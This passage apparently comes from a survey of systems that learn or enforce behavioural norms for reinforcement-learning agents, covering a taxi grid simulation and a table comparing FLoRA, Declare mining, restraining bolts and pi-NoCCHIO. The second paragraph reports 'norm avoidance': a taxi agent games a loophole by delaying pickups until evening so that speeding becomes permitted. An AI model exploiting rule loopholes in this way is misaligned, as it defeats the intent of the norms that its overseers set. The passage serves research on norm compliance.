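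The simulation was a 10 by 10 grid with three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Position, time of day and whether a passenger is on board give at most about 2,400 states. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes, and the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. The debate is unlikely to limit the system's size, since evaluating 2,000 arguments with 13,000 conflicts between them took about 6 milliseconds. A table of values for every state and action would limit it much sooner.

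In a variant where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi exploited a loophole in the company's arguments, which allowed speeding when the taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening. It waited until evening before picking anyone up, and then drove fast without committing a violation. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". The readable rules made the loophole easy to understand but did not prevent it. If ARIA had learned the exception from drivers who were late through no fault of their own, an agent could exploit it in the same way.

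### The applications compared

The table uses the largest published setting for each system. "Temporal depth" means how far into the past or future a rule can refer, and how many events it can connect.

| | FLoRA | Declare mining | Restraining bolts with deep networks | π-NoCCHIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions | 83 predicates | 26 activities in the larger log, 624 in the more varied one | 5 events | About 20 facts |
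| State space | Continuous city traffic | None; only the order of events | 83 game features, or images | About 2,400 states |
| Temporal depth | A four-second plan, without the order of two events | A whole case, but only two activities per rule | A whole game, with a trigger, a duty and a deadline | The present step, including the time of day |
| Norms | 124 learned rules | Every filled-in template above the threshold | Up to 3, including permissions | 3 |
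| Data | Over 100 hours of human driving | 1.2 million real events, enlarged to 96 million | Up to 20 million simulated steps per agent | 2 million simulated steps |
| Supplied by people | Predicates, candidate plans and the future paths of other cars | Templates, activity names and a support threshold | Norms, their ranking and the labelling function | Norms, exceptions and facts |

Only FLoRA and the Declare miners learn their rules from real behaviour, and neither can express the gate norm in general. Restraining bolts can express it, but a person has to write the norm. ILCL inferred norms with "until" from demonstrations, but only in simulated robot tasks.

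Nobody appears to have reported a system that infers norms linking three or more events from recordings of people in a continuous environment. There also appear to be no reports of inferring dozens of norms with memory and then training a deep network to obey them together, or of learning such norms from raw video without a list of propositions.
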